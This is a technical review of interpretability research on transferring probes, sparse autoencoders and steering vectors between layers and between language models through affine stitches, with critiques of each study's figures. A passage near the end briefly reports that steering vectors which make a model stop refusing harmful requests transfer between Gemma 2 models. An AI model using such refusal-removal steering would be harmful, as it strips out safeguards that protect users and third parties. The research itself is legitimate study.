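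For masked words, Yom Din and colleagues found that the identity map's precision was close to zero in the first ten layers of the 24-layer BERT, while the fitted map reached between 8 and 52%. The difference in task probably explains much of the conflict. In the test by Kao and colleagues, the input already contains the word and the stream only has to preserve it in a readable form, whereas the model has to work out a masked word from other tokens. Kao and colleagues also got weaker results at the 24-layer size, but Yom Din and colleagues saw the same trends in the 12-layer version.

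This suggests that the identity of the input word can keep the same format through most of the network while the format of the prediction changes. The logit lens also tends to return the input token in BLOOM and OPT-125M, which fits this interpretation. Kao and colleagues doubt that residual connections alone explain their result, since BERT-large also has residual connections.

### Moving a probe from layer to layer

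Probes can test for properties that have nothing to do with the next token. The experimenter trains a probe to detect a property in one layer's hidden states, then applies it unchanged at other layers. If the probe still works at another layer, the two layers encode the property along similar directions.

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, applied probes from one layer to the states of other layers in an 8-layer transformer they had trained to solve Sudoku. The 243 probes were trained to detect whether a given digit was already present in a given row, column or box. Probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, while probes from layers 4 to 7 were almost perfect throughout that range. The model also uses the probes' directions, since editing its states along them to make a digit appear already taken changed its top choice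 in 99% of cases.

Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the sharp change at layer 4 occurs because the early layers lack the information, although it resembles a switch to a new format. A failed transfer can have either cause, and checking whether a probe trained on the early layer works on that same layer distinguishes them.

A probe can also fail because its threshold is wrong. When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the same probes later in a puzzle's solution, the share of fully correct answers fell towards zero, because the board held more digits than in the training examples. AUC, which measures how well a probe ranks positive cases above negative ones regardless of threshold, stayed at 1.0 in the middle layers.

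This affects how to interpret *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026), a study of Greek word order. Greek marks subject and object by case endings, so a clause can start with the subject or the verb and keep the same meaning. The main model was a Greek version of Llama 3.1 8B with 32 layers. Probes for word order transferred well among layers 5 to 19, which overlap with the long run of similar middle layers that Sun and colleagues found in Llama 2.

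A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 had an AUC below chance on the early layers, where it classified 99.3% of verb-first clauses as subject-first. The signs of the probe weights also flipped around layer 22. Zacharopoulos and colleagues infer that late layers recode word order towards the usual subject-first form. The pattern recurred in two related models and with 1,024 sentences instead of 128.

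The 99.3% is weaker evidence of a reversal than it seems, because the probe also classified 98.0% of subject-first clauses as subject-first. It gave nearly every clause the same label, which a badly placed threshold alone could cause. The AUC below chance is better evidence. But the probes received only the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the hidden states. These four numbers describe the distribution of values and discard most information about direction, so a change in that distribution could cause the flip even if the model still encoded word order along the same direction. Repeating the test with probes on the full hidden states would distinguish these explanations.

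## Affine stitches between models of different sizes in one family

Two separately trained models don't share coordinates the way two layers of one model do, so a stitch between them has to learn the translation from data. This should be easiest for two models from one family, which differ in size but have the same tokenizer and similar training text.

The most detailed study of this case is *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen et al., NeurIPS 2025). Chen and colleagues stitched three pairs of models: Pythia with 70 and 160 million parameters, GPT-2 Small and Medium, and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Below, A is the smaller model of each pair and B is the larger.

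### Two maps and one loss

For each pair, they trained an "up" map from A to B and a "down" map from B to A:

$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = P_\uparrow h_A + c_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = P_\downarrow h_B + c_\downarrow$$

The obvious way to train a stitch is to minimize the target's next-token loss. But this means running the target's later layers, and computing gradients through them, at every training step. Chen and colleagues minimized the reconstruction error instead, which avoids this cost. The loss for each token is

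$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} ={}& \mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(h_A),\, h_B\big) + \mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(h_B),\, h_A\big) \\ &+ \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)),\, h_A\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)),\, h_B\big)\end{aligned}$$

The terms without $\alpha$ train each map to predict the other model's states. The terms with $\alpha$ are an inversion penalty, which trains each map to undo the other. The team tried several strengths and chose $\alpha = 1$. One reason for the penalty is that they also used the maps to transfer sparse autoencoders, which involves mapping B's states to A and back.

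The training data were 180,000 samples of web text, each up to 512 tokens long (128 for Gemma), without special tokens such as the start-of-text marker. Two passes over the data were enough, and the team thinks one would probably have been enough too.

Balogh and Jelasity, in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, call training a stitch on the target's task "task loss matching" and training it on the target's hidden states "direct matching". Task loss matching can find a map that lowers the target's loss but whose outputs look nothing like the target's usual states, so a low loss doesn't necessarily mean that the two models store information similarly. Direct matching rules out such maps. But like $R^2$, it doesn't account for which errors affect the output, so some other affine map could well give a lower downstream loss. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that how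 the stitch is trained matters in vision models, and they propose matching the target's final features first and then training on the task.

### The size and rank of the map

Pythia-70M has 6 layers and a residual stream of width 512, and Pythia-160M has 12 layers and a width of 768, according to a copy of the Pythia documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The matrix $P_\uparrow$ therefore has $768 \times 512 = 393{,}216$ entries, and $c_\uparrow$ adds 768 more. The down map has the same number of matrix entries and a vector of length 512, so the two maps have 787,712 parameters in total, about 0.5% as many as Pythia-160M. The up map has about an eighteenth as many parameters as one layer of that model.

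Overfitting is not a concern because the map predicts each coordinate of B from 512 numbers and a constant, and it trains on up to 92 million different tokens.

The width of A also limits the map's rank. $P_\uparrow$ has only 512 columns, so the mapped states vary along at most 512 of the 768 dimensions of B's stream. In at least 256 independent directions, the mapped state has the same component for every token. If B normally stores information in those directions, its later layers receive a constant instead.

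### Choosing the layers

Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in A and picked the layer in B whose hidden states were most closely related to it, as measured by singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). SVCCA first reduces each set of hidden states to the directions with the most variance, which removes noise. It then finds one direction in A's stream and one in B's along which the states of the same tokens correlate as strongly as possible. It repeats this for further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. The score doesn't change under any invertible linear mixing of the directions kept, so it measures how well a linear map could relate the two layers.

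For layer 3 of the 6-layer Pythia, the best match was layer 4 of the 12-layer one. Layer 6 of GPT-2 Small (12 layers) matched layer 10 of GPT-2 Medium (24 layers). Both matches are somewhat earlier than the same relative depth. Csordás and colleagues, in contrast, found the best linear fit between two Qwen2.5 models at the same relative depth. The Gemma stitch connects layers 20 and 33, about three quarters of the way through each model, because the team also used it for steering. In all cases the stitch operates on the states that enter the layer.

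### Closed-form alternatives

Without the inversion penalty, each map is an ordinary regression problem, and a formula gives the answer directly. Let the columns of $X$ be A's hidden states minus their average $\bar{x}$, and the columns of $Y$ be B's hidden states for the same tokens minus their average $\bar{y}$. Ridge regression minimizes

$$\lVert P X - Y \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert P \rVert_F^2$$

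where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$P = Y X^\top \big(X X^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1}, \qquad c = \bar{y} - P\bar{x}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is least squares, which Yom Din and colleagues used within a single model (without the constant). A positive $\lambda$ discourages large weights on directions in which A's states barely vary. If the states have a total squared size of $s^2$ along one of their principal directions, ridge multiplies the least-squares weights for that direction by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$. The formula uses only averages and the products $XX^\top$ and $YX^\top$, which one can accumulate in a single pass over the text. The inversion penalty multiplies the two maps together, so no such formula gives both at once. Chen and colleagues therefore trained them by gradient descent.

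Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations or, if B is wider, matrices $Q$ with orthonormal columns. Such a matrix preserves lengths, so

$$\lVert QX - Y \rVert_F^2 = \lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(Q^\top Y X^\top\big)$$

Only the last term depends on $Q$. If the singular value decomposition of $YX^\top$ is $U \Sigma V^\top$, the best choice is $Q = UV^\top$.

A good Procrustes fit is stronger evidence of a shared format than a good ridge fit, because ridge can turn a weak direction in A into a dominant one in B, whereas a rotation preserves all lengths and angles. However, Procrustes fits worse if the two models give the same features different sizes. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026), which aligns several models at once, starts with Procrustes and then adds a correction shared by all the models, because this gave the best results when matching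 items across models. Closed-form maps can be good enough for stitching. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* uses them to connect encoders and decoders from separately trained networks, including text encoders with image decoders, without further training.

### How well the stitched models predict text

The table gives the loss in nats on held-out text. A → B denotes a stitch that runs the first layers of A, then the up map, then the remaining layers of B.

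| Pair | A | B | A → B | B → A | A → B → A | B → A → B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues express the gaps as percentages of the loss. Going up costs Pythia 27%, for example. This sounds moderate, but the loss is a logarithm, so the ratio of perplexities gives a better idea of the damage. For Pythia it is $e^{3.99-3.14} \approx 2.3$. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token falls from 4.3% to 1.9%. These are the ratios for all the stitches, each relative to the model whose later layers run:

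| Pair | A → B | B → A | A → B → A | B → A → B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 2.34 | 1.84 | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 1.36 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.51 | 1.23 | 1.01 | 1.35 |

According to the abstract of the NeurIPS version, small and large models learn "highly similar representation spaces". The stitches do carry a lot of information. Guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8 nats, while the worst stitch in the table has a loss of 4.21. A map with so few parameters could hardly achieve this if the two models encoded text in unrelated ways.

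None of the stitches predicts better than the smaller model, A, does alone. A stitch from A to B could in principle do better, because it combines the first layers of A with the later layers of a better model. The GPT-2 stitch about equals GPT-2 Small (3.08 against 3.07 nats), while the Pythia stitch is 0.39 nats worse than Pythia-70M and the Gemma stitch is 0.76 nats worse than Gemma 2 2B. The stitches from B to A are also worse than A, by 0.21 to 0.61 nats.

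Chen and colleagues remark that the worse model, usually the smaller one, limits the performance of the stitch. This could fully explain the GPT-2 result, where the stitched model does just as well as the small one. It can't be the whole explanation for Pythia and Gemma, because the small model's own later layers perform much better on the same hidden states. In those pairs, the translation loses some of the information in A's states.

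It is unclear why the GPT-2 pair does so much better than the other two. The three pairs differ in family, size and depth of the cut, and the Gemma figures come from shorter texts.

### Why the round trips look so good

Mapping a hidden state from A to B and back to A is nearly lossless for all three pairs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the state passes through only two matrices before returning to A, and none of B's layers run. B affects the result only through the training of the maps.

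A linear map into a larger space can nearly always be undone. Suppose A has two coordinates and B has three, and the up map sends $(a, b)$ to $(b,\ a,\ a+b)$. A down map that reads off the second and first coordinates recovers $(a, b)$ exactly, whatever B normally represents in those coordinates. In general, an up map loses nothing as long as its columns are linearly independent, which is true of almost any matrix with more rows than columns. Even a random matrix $Q$ with orthonormal columns gives a perfect round trip, since $Q^\top Q = I$. The inversion penalty also trains the maps to make the round trip accurate. A successful round trip therefore shows at most that the up map can predict B's states without losing much of what A's later layers need.

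Mapping the state from B to A and back to B is a stricter test because the state must pass through A's narrower stream. For Pythia, this removes at least 256 of the 768 dimensions, but the loss rises by only 0.15 nats. So 512 dimensions hold most of what the later layers of Pythia-160M use at this point. This test doesn't run A's layers either. A useful baseline would be to keep the 512 directions of B with the most variance, which might do equally well without a second model.

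This trip also helps explain the poor results from A to B. It ends with the same up map, so the resulting states have the same rank limit. Pythia-160M has a loss of 3.29 on these states, compared with 3.99 when the up map is applied to the real states of Pythia-70M. The rank limit therefore accounts for at most 0.15 of the 0.85 nats that the one-way stitch adds to the loss. For GPT-2 it accounts for at most 0.04 of 0.31, and for Gemma at most 0.30 of 0.92. Most of the added loss must come from a difference between A's real states and the states that the down map produces from B.

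Such a difference can exist even though the loss function trains the down map to imitate A. Suppose A's states hardly vary in some direction. The down map can write information from B there at a hundredth of its normal size, which adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error, and the up map can multiply it by a hundred. The round trip then preserves information that A never represents. Real states of A have only noise in that direction, which the up map also multiplies. Removing the inversion penalty, fitting both maps by ridge regression and repeating the measurements would test this directly.

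### Stitching Llama models to save computation

Some engineers stitch a small model to a large one to get a model of intermediate size, because stitching costs less than training a new model. Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, propose a way to choose which layers to stitch and test it mainly on image models, with one experiment on language models.

They train a probe at every layer to predict the model's final output, which for a language model is the next token. For layer $i$ of the source and layer $j$ of the target, with $p_i$ and $q_j$ as the predictions of the two probes, the score is

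$$\Gamma(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, q_j)}{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(q_j \,\|\, q_{j+1})}$$

A low score is good. The numerator is small if the two layers have reached similar predictions. The denominator is large if the target's next layer changes the prediction a lot, on the theory that such a layer can absorb a mismatch. (One could also argue the opposite, that a layer with an important job needs an accurate input.)

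In the language experiment, Sanyal and colleagues joined the first layers of Llama 3.2 1B to the last layers of Llama 3.2 3B. The baseline was ESTA, an earlier method that chooses the layers by counting them. They fine-tuned each stitched model for ten epochs on 60% of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and tested it on the other 40%. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the model's answer shares with a reference answer, and ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of adjacent words.

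| Method | Parameters | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESTA | 1.6 billion | 0.576 | 0.304 |
| KLAS | 1.4 billion | 0.593 | 0.337 |
| ESTA | 2.7 billion | 0.631 | 0.353 |
| KLAS | 2.6 billion | 0.645 | 0.379 |

The KLAS models score 0.014 to 0.017 higher on ROUGE-1 and 0.026 to 0.033 higher on ROUGE-2, with slightly fewer parameters. This is modest evidence that the choice of layers matters. The scores are weaker evidence of whether the two Llama models were compatible before fine-tuning, since ten epochs of it can repair a bad connection. The comparison also leaves out the two original models, so one can't tell whether any stitched model beats Llama 3.2 1B after the same fine-tuning. ROUGE also doesn't measure truth, so an answer that differs from the reference only by the word "not" would score well.

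For stitches between Swin models, a family of vision transformers, Sanyal and colleagues checked how well different scores predicted the drop in accuracy after fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.84 for $\Gamma$, 0.42 for the squared distance between hidden states and 0.28 for CKA. Chen and colleagues chose their layers using SVCCA, which wasn't in this test but also compares hidden states without considering how they affect the output. Other pairs of layers might therefore have given lower losses for Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma.

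Sanyal and colleagues always stitched from the smaller model to the larger, because earlier work on image models had found this direction more stable and more accurate. The losses above show no consistent advantage for this direction in frozen language models. It gave the lower loss for Pythia and GPT-2 but the higher loss for Gemma.

### A negative result in Pythia

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, asked whether one model could pass a useful intermediate result to another through a stitch instead of writing it out as text. The source was Pythia-160M and the target was Pythia-410M, with the cut two thirds through each model (layers 8 and 16). They rescaled the target's hidden states to length one, then fitted a linear map to them. The fit was good by the usual measures, with an $R^2$ of 0.88 and an average cosine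 similarity of 0.97 between the mapped states and the target's own.

Both models then read the same 396 multi-hop questions, each with a passage of context. Answering a multi-hop question requires combining several facts. While the target read the text, the experimenters changed its hidden states at layer 16 in various ways. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right word or phrase.

| States at layer 16 of Pythia-410M | Correct answers |
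|---|---|
| Its own, unchanged | 8.84% |
| Its own, taken out and put back | 8.84% |
| Its own plus the mapped state at a strength of 0.01 | 9.26% |
| A blend with the mapped state at a strength of 0.30 | 4.88% |
| The mapped state, rescaled to normal length | 0.76% |
| The mapped state, not rescaled | 0.25% |
| Mapped states from a different question | 0.59% |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0.00% |
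| Zeros | 0.25% |

Figures for conditions that involve the map or random vectors are averages over three runs. Only the condition that adds a very small amount of the mapped state scored above the baseline. The difference is 0.42 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.42 to 1.26), which could easily be chance. Letting Pythia-160M write a text message for the larger model didn't help either (8.33%).

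Replacing the target's states with the mapped vectors cut its score from 35 right answers in 396 to one. The mapped vectors were too short, with an average length of 0.85 compared with 68.70 for the target's own states, but correcting their length raised the score only to three. Zhang and Xin conclude that the remaining error in direction matters more, and that a good fit to a model's hidden states doesn't guarantee that the model can use the result.

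The lack of a gain is less informative than the collapse. Pythia-410M had already processed the whole question, and the map was trained to reproduce the hidden state that Pythia-410M computes by itself. A perfect map would therefore have scored 8.84%, the same as putting the model's own states back. A gain would require the source's states to contain useful information that the target's states lack, which is unlikely when the source is a smaller model processing the same text.

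The collapse shows that a cosine of 0.97 isn't enough. If the states have equal lengths, it leaves an error of about 23% of that length. Liu and colleagues found differences of a similar size between consecutive layers of OPT models, yet most models still work without one of their middle layers. So the damage depends heavily on the direction of the error. A component common to all hidden states may also have inflated the average cosine, as with the similarity between layers. The control also suggests this, because mapped states from a different question did about as badly as the correct ones. Pythia-410M showed no sign of being able to use anything specific to the question once the states had been replaced.

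This seems to conflict with the stitch from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, which also replaces the target's states and still predicts text fairly well, but the two studies measure different things. A model whose perplexity has more than doubled may still write passable sentences but fail at questions that the intact model gets right only 9% of the time. The maps also differ, since Chen and colleagues fitted theirs to hidden states at their natural length and included a constant, so it could learn how long each state should be.

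Zhang and Xin limit their claim to one pair of models, one depth, one kind of task and one linear map, with a frozen target. Their result shows that a high $R^2$ and cosine don't guarantee that a stitch works, but another affine map between these two models might still work. Measuring the stitched model's next-token loss on ordinary text, and then refitting the map on unscaled states, would show how much of the failure comes from the map and how much from the difficulty of the questions.

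## Carrying features, probes and steering vectors through a stitch

Replacing a model's whole hidden state requires an accurate stitch, because every error in the mapped state reaches the later layers. Researchers often want to carry over much less, such as a direction in a small model that detects a topic or changes how the model responds. A stitch can translate such a direction for use in a larger model, which saves repeating the work of finding it, but the translation rule depends on whether the direction is used for detection or for changing the model's behavior.

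### Two transfer rules

Let A be the model in which someone found the direction and B the model in which we want to use it. As before, the up map $P_\uparrow h_A + c_\uparrow$ carries A's states to B, and the down map $P_\downarrow h_B + c_\downarrow$ carries B's states to A.

A steering vector $v$ is a direction that an experimenter adds to the hidden state to change what the model does. In A it moves the state from $h_A$ to $h_A + v$. The mapped state then moves by

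$$\big(P_\uparrow (h_A + v) + c_\uparrow\big) - \big(P_\uparrow h_A + c_\uparrow\big) = P_\uparrow v$$

The constant cancels, so a steering vector goes through the matrix alone.

A probe turns a hidden state into a score, $w^\top h_A + \beta$. To apply it to B, one can map B's state down first:

$$w^\top (P_\downarrow h_B + c_\downarrow) + \beta = (P_\downarrow^\top w)^\top h_B + (w^\top c_\downarrow + \beta)$$

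This is a probe on B with direction $P_\downarrow^\top w$. We therefore transfer a probe by applying the transpose of the reverse map to its direction, and the constant only shifts its threshold.

Suppose A stores two features as $(a, b)$ and B stores them as $(10a, b)$. The steering vector $(1, 1)$, which raises both features by one, becomes $(10, 1)$ in B. The probe $(1, 1)$, which computes $a + b$, becomes $(0.1, 1)$ and still computes $0.1 \cdot 10a + b = a + b$. If the probe were mapped like a steering vector, it would become $(10, 1)$ and compute $100a + b$, so $b$ would barely affect the result. If the two maps are a rotation and its inverse, $P_\downarrow^\top$ equals $P_\uparrow$ and both rules give the same result.

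Under these rules, if the maps undo each other, then $(P_\downarrow^\top w)^\top (P_\uparrow v) = w^\top v$, so adding the transferred vector changes the transferred probe's score by as much as adding the original vector changes the original probe's score.

### Rewriting a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

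$$f = \sigma(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

The vector $f$ has thousands of entries, one for each feature, and $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero. Training makes $\hat{h}$ resemble $h$. Researchers use SAEs because many features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as geometric terms or the noun after "the". Each row of $W_e$ works like a probe for one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is the direction that feature adds to the state.

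To use A's SAE on B, Chen and colleagues map B's state down, apply the SAE and map the result up. Since the maps are affine, the whole computation is another SAE:

$$W_e' = W_e P_\downarrow, \quad b_e' = W_e c_\downarrow + b_e, \quad W_d' = P_\uparrow W_d, \quad b_d' = P_\uparrow b_d + c_\uparrow$$

The rows of $W_e$ transform like probes, and the columns of $W_d$ transform like steering vectors. The bias $b_d$ is a position in the stream, not a displacement, so mapping it includes the stitch's constant term.

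The table compares the original SAEs on the smaller models with the rewritten ones on the larger models. Unexplained variance is $1 - R^2$. The rise in loss, in nats, is the increase caused by replacing the hidden state with the SAE's output.

| Pair | Unexplained variance, original | Transferred | Rise in loss, original | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
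| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The transferred SAEs beat random ones but are poor replacements for SAEs trained on the larger model. Chen and colleagues partly explain this by noting that a transferred SAE can only detect and write features within a subspace as wide as A's stream.

This can't explain most of the rise in loss for Pythia and GPT-2. Mapping B's states down and up again without an SAE passes through the same subspace, and it raised the loss by only 0.15 nats for Pythia and 0.04 for GPT-2. Adding the loss the original SAE causes in the smaller model brings the totals to 0.51 and 0.12 nats, far below the measured 2.16 and 0.96. (For Gemma the same sum is 0.80, close to the measured 0.85.) These losses need not add up, but the gap suggests that the SAE reconstructs states mapped from B much worse than real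 states of A. If the down map puts information from B in directions where A's states barely vary, as the previous section suggested, training an SAE on A does nothing to make it preserve that information.

### A head start in training

A transferred SAE can still be a good starting point for training. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M from random weights and from the transferred SAE. Starting from the transferred SAE took 30 to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance, including the computation used to fit the stitch. The transferred features also changed direction less during training, so the stitch had placed them closer to their final directions.

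This saving assumes that an SAE for the small model already exists. By the paper's estimates, a full run takes $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations for the SAE on Pythia-70M, $12 \times 10^{16}$ for the one on Pythia-160M and $0.14 \times 10^{16}$ for the stitch. If the saving holds for full runs, someone who needs both SAEs saves about 18 to 30% of the total. Someone who needs only the larger one would use less compute by training it directly, unless they can download the smaller one. The estimates leave out the compute needed to run the language models and collect hidden states.

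For small dictionaries, the stitch takes more computation than it saves. For larger ones, the advantage of starting from transferred weights probably shrinks as training continues. Chen and colleagues fitted the reconstruction error as a power of the computation used, and the error fell faster when training started from random weights than from transferred ones (exponents of 0.16 and 0.14 for Pythia, 0.15 and 0.10 for GPT-2). They consider these fits approximate. Dictionaries that start from transferred weights also inherit features that never activate.

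### Probes and language steering

Chen and colleagues tested probe transfer between the two Pythia models on eight classification tasks. One type of probe used up to 50 SAE features, those whose average activation differed most between the two classes. Without retraining, the transferred probes did clearly better than chance on most tasks but failed on those about programming languages and human languages. Retraining them on the same transferred features brought accuracy close to that of probes using the larger model's own SAE, including on the tasks that had failed. The features therefore carried the information, but the old weights or threshold no longer worked with them. Probes on the full hidden state transferred better and reached about the same accuracy as probes trained on Pythia-160M.

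In the steering test, Chen and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 answer English prompts in another language, which the prompts didn't ask for. For each of 20 languages, the steering vector was the difference between the average hidden state on text in that language and the average on English text. While the model responded to 163 prompts, they held the hidden state's component along this vector at its usual value for the target language. The table gives the percentage of responses that were in the target language, for some of the 20 languages.

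| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Italian | 7 | 56 | 69 | 60 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Hungarian | 2 | 1 | 72 | 6 |
| Average of all 20 | 32 | 22 | 54 | 29 |

German and Spanish transfer almost perfectly in both directions, while Czech and Hungarian hardly transfer at all.

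The averages for the 9B model make the transfer look better than it is. In ten languages, the 9B model's own vectors reached at most 17%. These ten are consecutive when the languages are sorted by two-letter code, from Finnish to Romanian, and the 2B model's own vectors worked in all of them, so a fault in part of the experiment seems more likely than something special about these languages. In the other ten, the 9B model's own vectors averaged 58% and the transferred ones 20%.

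Transfer worked better for languages common in OpenWebText, the mostly English text used to fit the stitch. This makes sense because the reconstruction error gives little weight to directions that rarely matter in that text. A stitch fitted on multilingual text would show whether the Czech vector fails because the models represent Czech differently or because the original stitch never learned to carry it over.

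Steering Gemma's chat versions to follow formatting instructions gave weaker results. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed the steering vectors right after special chat markers, which don't occur in the stitch's training text.

### Semantic and structural features

To find out which features survive a stitch, Chen and colleagues needed a score for each one. They multiplied a feature's activation at a token by the amount its direction adds to the score of the next token in the text:

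$$s_i(t) = f_i(h_t)\,\big(W_U d_i\big)_{y_{t+1}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's column in $W_d$, $W_U$ is the output head and $y_{t+1}$ is the next token. The attribution correlation is the correlation over many tokens between this quantity for the original feature in A and the same quantity for its transferred copy in B. It is high if the two features activate on the same tokens and support the same predictions. Because it applies the output head directly to a feature from a middle layer, it does not capture the feature's effects through later layers.

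They then sorted the features into structural and semantic ones. They had another language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the grammar and punctuation but replacing the content words. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it activated somewhere in the original and all five rewrites, as a feature for the last comma in a list would. They called the other features, such as one for food, semantic.

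In all three pairs of models, structural features transferred fairly consistently, but semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model keeps the same basic structure for language and uses its extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings.

They also mention a simpler explanation, that structural features activate more often, so reproducing them accurately reduces the stitch's error more. The sorting adds to this problem because a feature that activates often is more likely to appear in all six versions, and so count as structural, whatever it represents. A feature for the word "But" also counts as structural, because the rewriting leaves such words unchanged. Comparing structural and semantic features that activate equally often would separate the two explanations.

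Two smaller case studies tested whether features keep their function in the larger model. Entropy features adjust how confident a prediction is by writing large vectors in directions that the output head almost ignores. This changes the length of the state, which changes the size of all the scores through the final normalization. Chen and colleagues found two such features in GPT-2 Small. Their copies in GPT-2 Medium were also large and lay mostly in directions that the output head ignores.

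An attention-deactivation feature makes a later attention head attend to the first token of the text, as heads tend to do when they have no useful output. One feature in GPT-2 Small does this, and its transferred copy did the same to a head in GPT-2 Medium. This is weaker evidence than the entropy features provide, because the copy had the opposite effect on another head, and because GPT-2 Medium has more than 200 heads after the stitch, so a search is likely to find one that shows the effect by chance.

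### The Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis

These results concern particular pairs of models. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose a general claim: if two models share a tokenizer and training data, there are layers $l_S$ and $l_T$ and an affine map such that

$$h^T_{l_T}(x) \approx P\,h^S_{l_S}(x) + c$$

for all inputs that resemble the training data. Here S is the source and T the target. The claim is hard to refute because it doesn't say how good the approximation must be, and Bello and colleagues say that they left such details open on purpose.

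Their argument assumes that both models represent the same universal set of features, with the same strengths, and that each stores a linear projection of them in its own narrower stream. Converting from one model to the other would mean undoing the first projection and applying the second.

However, no map can recover a feature that the source's projection has discarded, unless that feature is correlated with the ones that remain. The argument therefore also requires the source to keep the features the target uses, which is least likely when the source is the smaller model.

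As evidence for the universal features, Bello and colleagues tried to predict the SAE directions of Gemma 2 2B from those of Gemma 2 9B with a linear map. Each SAE has 16,384 features. The norm of the remaining error (the square root of its sum of squares) was about 114. Random matrices gave a much larger error, but this comparison depends on the lengths of the random vectors. If every SAE direction has length one, as is usual, the 2B directions together have a norm of $\sqrt{16384} = 128$. A regression on 3,584 unrelated columns would explain $3584/16384$, or 22%, of the squared norm by chance and leave an error of about 113. On that assumption, the fit is no better than chance. This wouldn't be surprising, since the regression matches features by number, and feature 500 of one SAE has no particular connection to feature 500 of the other.

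The steering tests are better evidence. Bello and colleagues fitted maps between the two Gemma models on ten million tokens and transferred steering vectors that make the model stop refusing harmful requests. The transferred vectors had about the same effect as the model's own, in both directions, although each measurement was an average over only 15 responses. They also steered the larger model towards capital letters, French and mentions of dogs. A map from the small model's SAE activations to the large model's hidden states worked better here than a map between hidden states.

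In a third test, the models chose between two answers to questions about their own behaviour. At each steering strength, Bello and colleagues found that the larger model's preferences under its own vector correlated highly with those under the transferred one for most tasks. These correlations would be high even if neither vector did anything, because the model prefers some answers more strongly than others without any steering. Correlating the changes in preference relative to the unsteered model would avoid this problem.

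Bello and colleagues also depart from the steering rule in these tests by adding the constant $c$ to each transferred vector. The constant shifts the position of the states but not the difference between them, so adding it pushes every transferred vector in the same irrelevant direction.

### Reading and steering across model families

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both rules on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They looked for truthfulness in answers and sentiment in reviews, at a layer slightly before the middle of each model.

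They first showed that the best probe and the best steering vector differ even within one model. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and $\Sigma$ the covariance within the classes. They tested the directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

A small $\lambda$ gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within each class, which makes a better probe. A large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference $\Delta\mu$. The best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, but steering always worked best with vectors closer to the mean difference. For this comparison, the vectors were scaled to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In Gemma, the mean difference for truthfulness had an AUC of only 0.60 but still steered the model.

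They fitted ridge maps between every pair of models on neutral text, then compared each transferred direction with the target model's own. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's above-chance AUC. Transferred mean differences, used as steering vectors, kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect. The steering vector kept less than the probe in eleven of the twelve cases, which covered three models and two concepts.

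Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak sharing. By these criteria, nine of the twelve cases are inconclusive, mostly because the steering figure falls between the two thresholds. In two cases both roles transfer strongly, and in one only the probe does.

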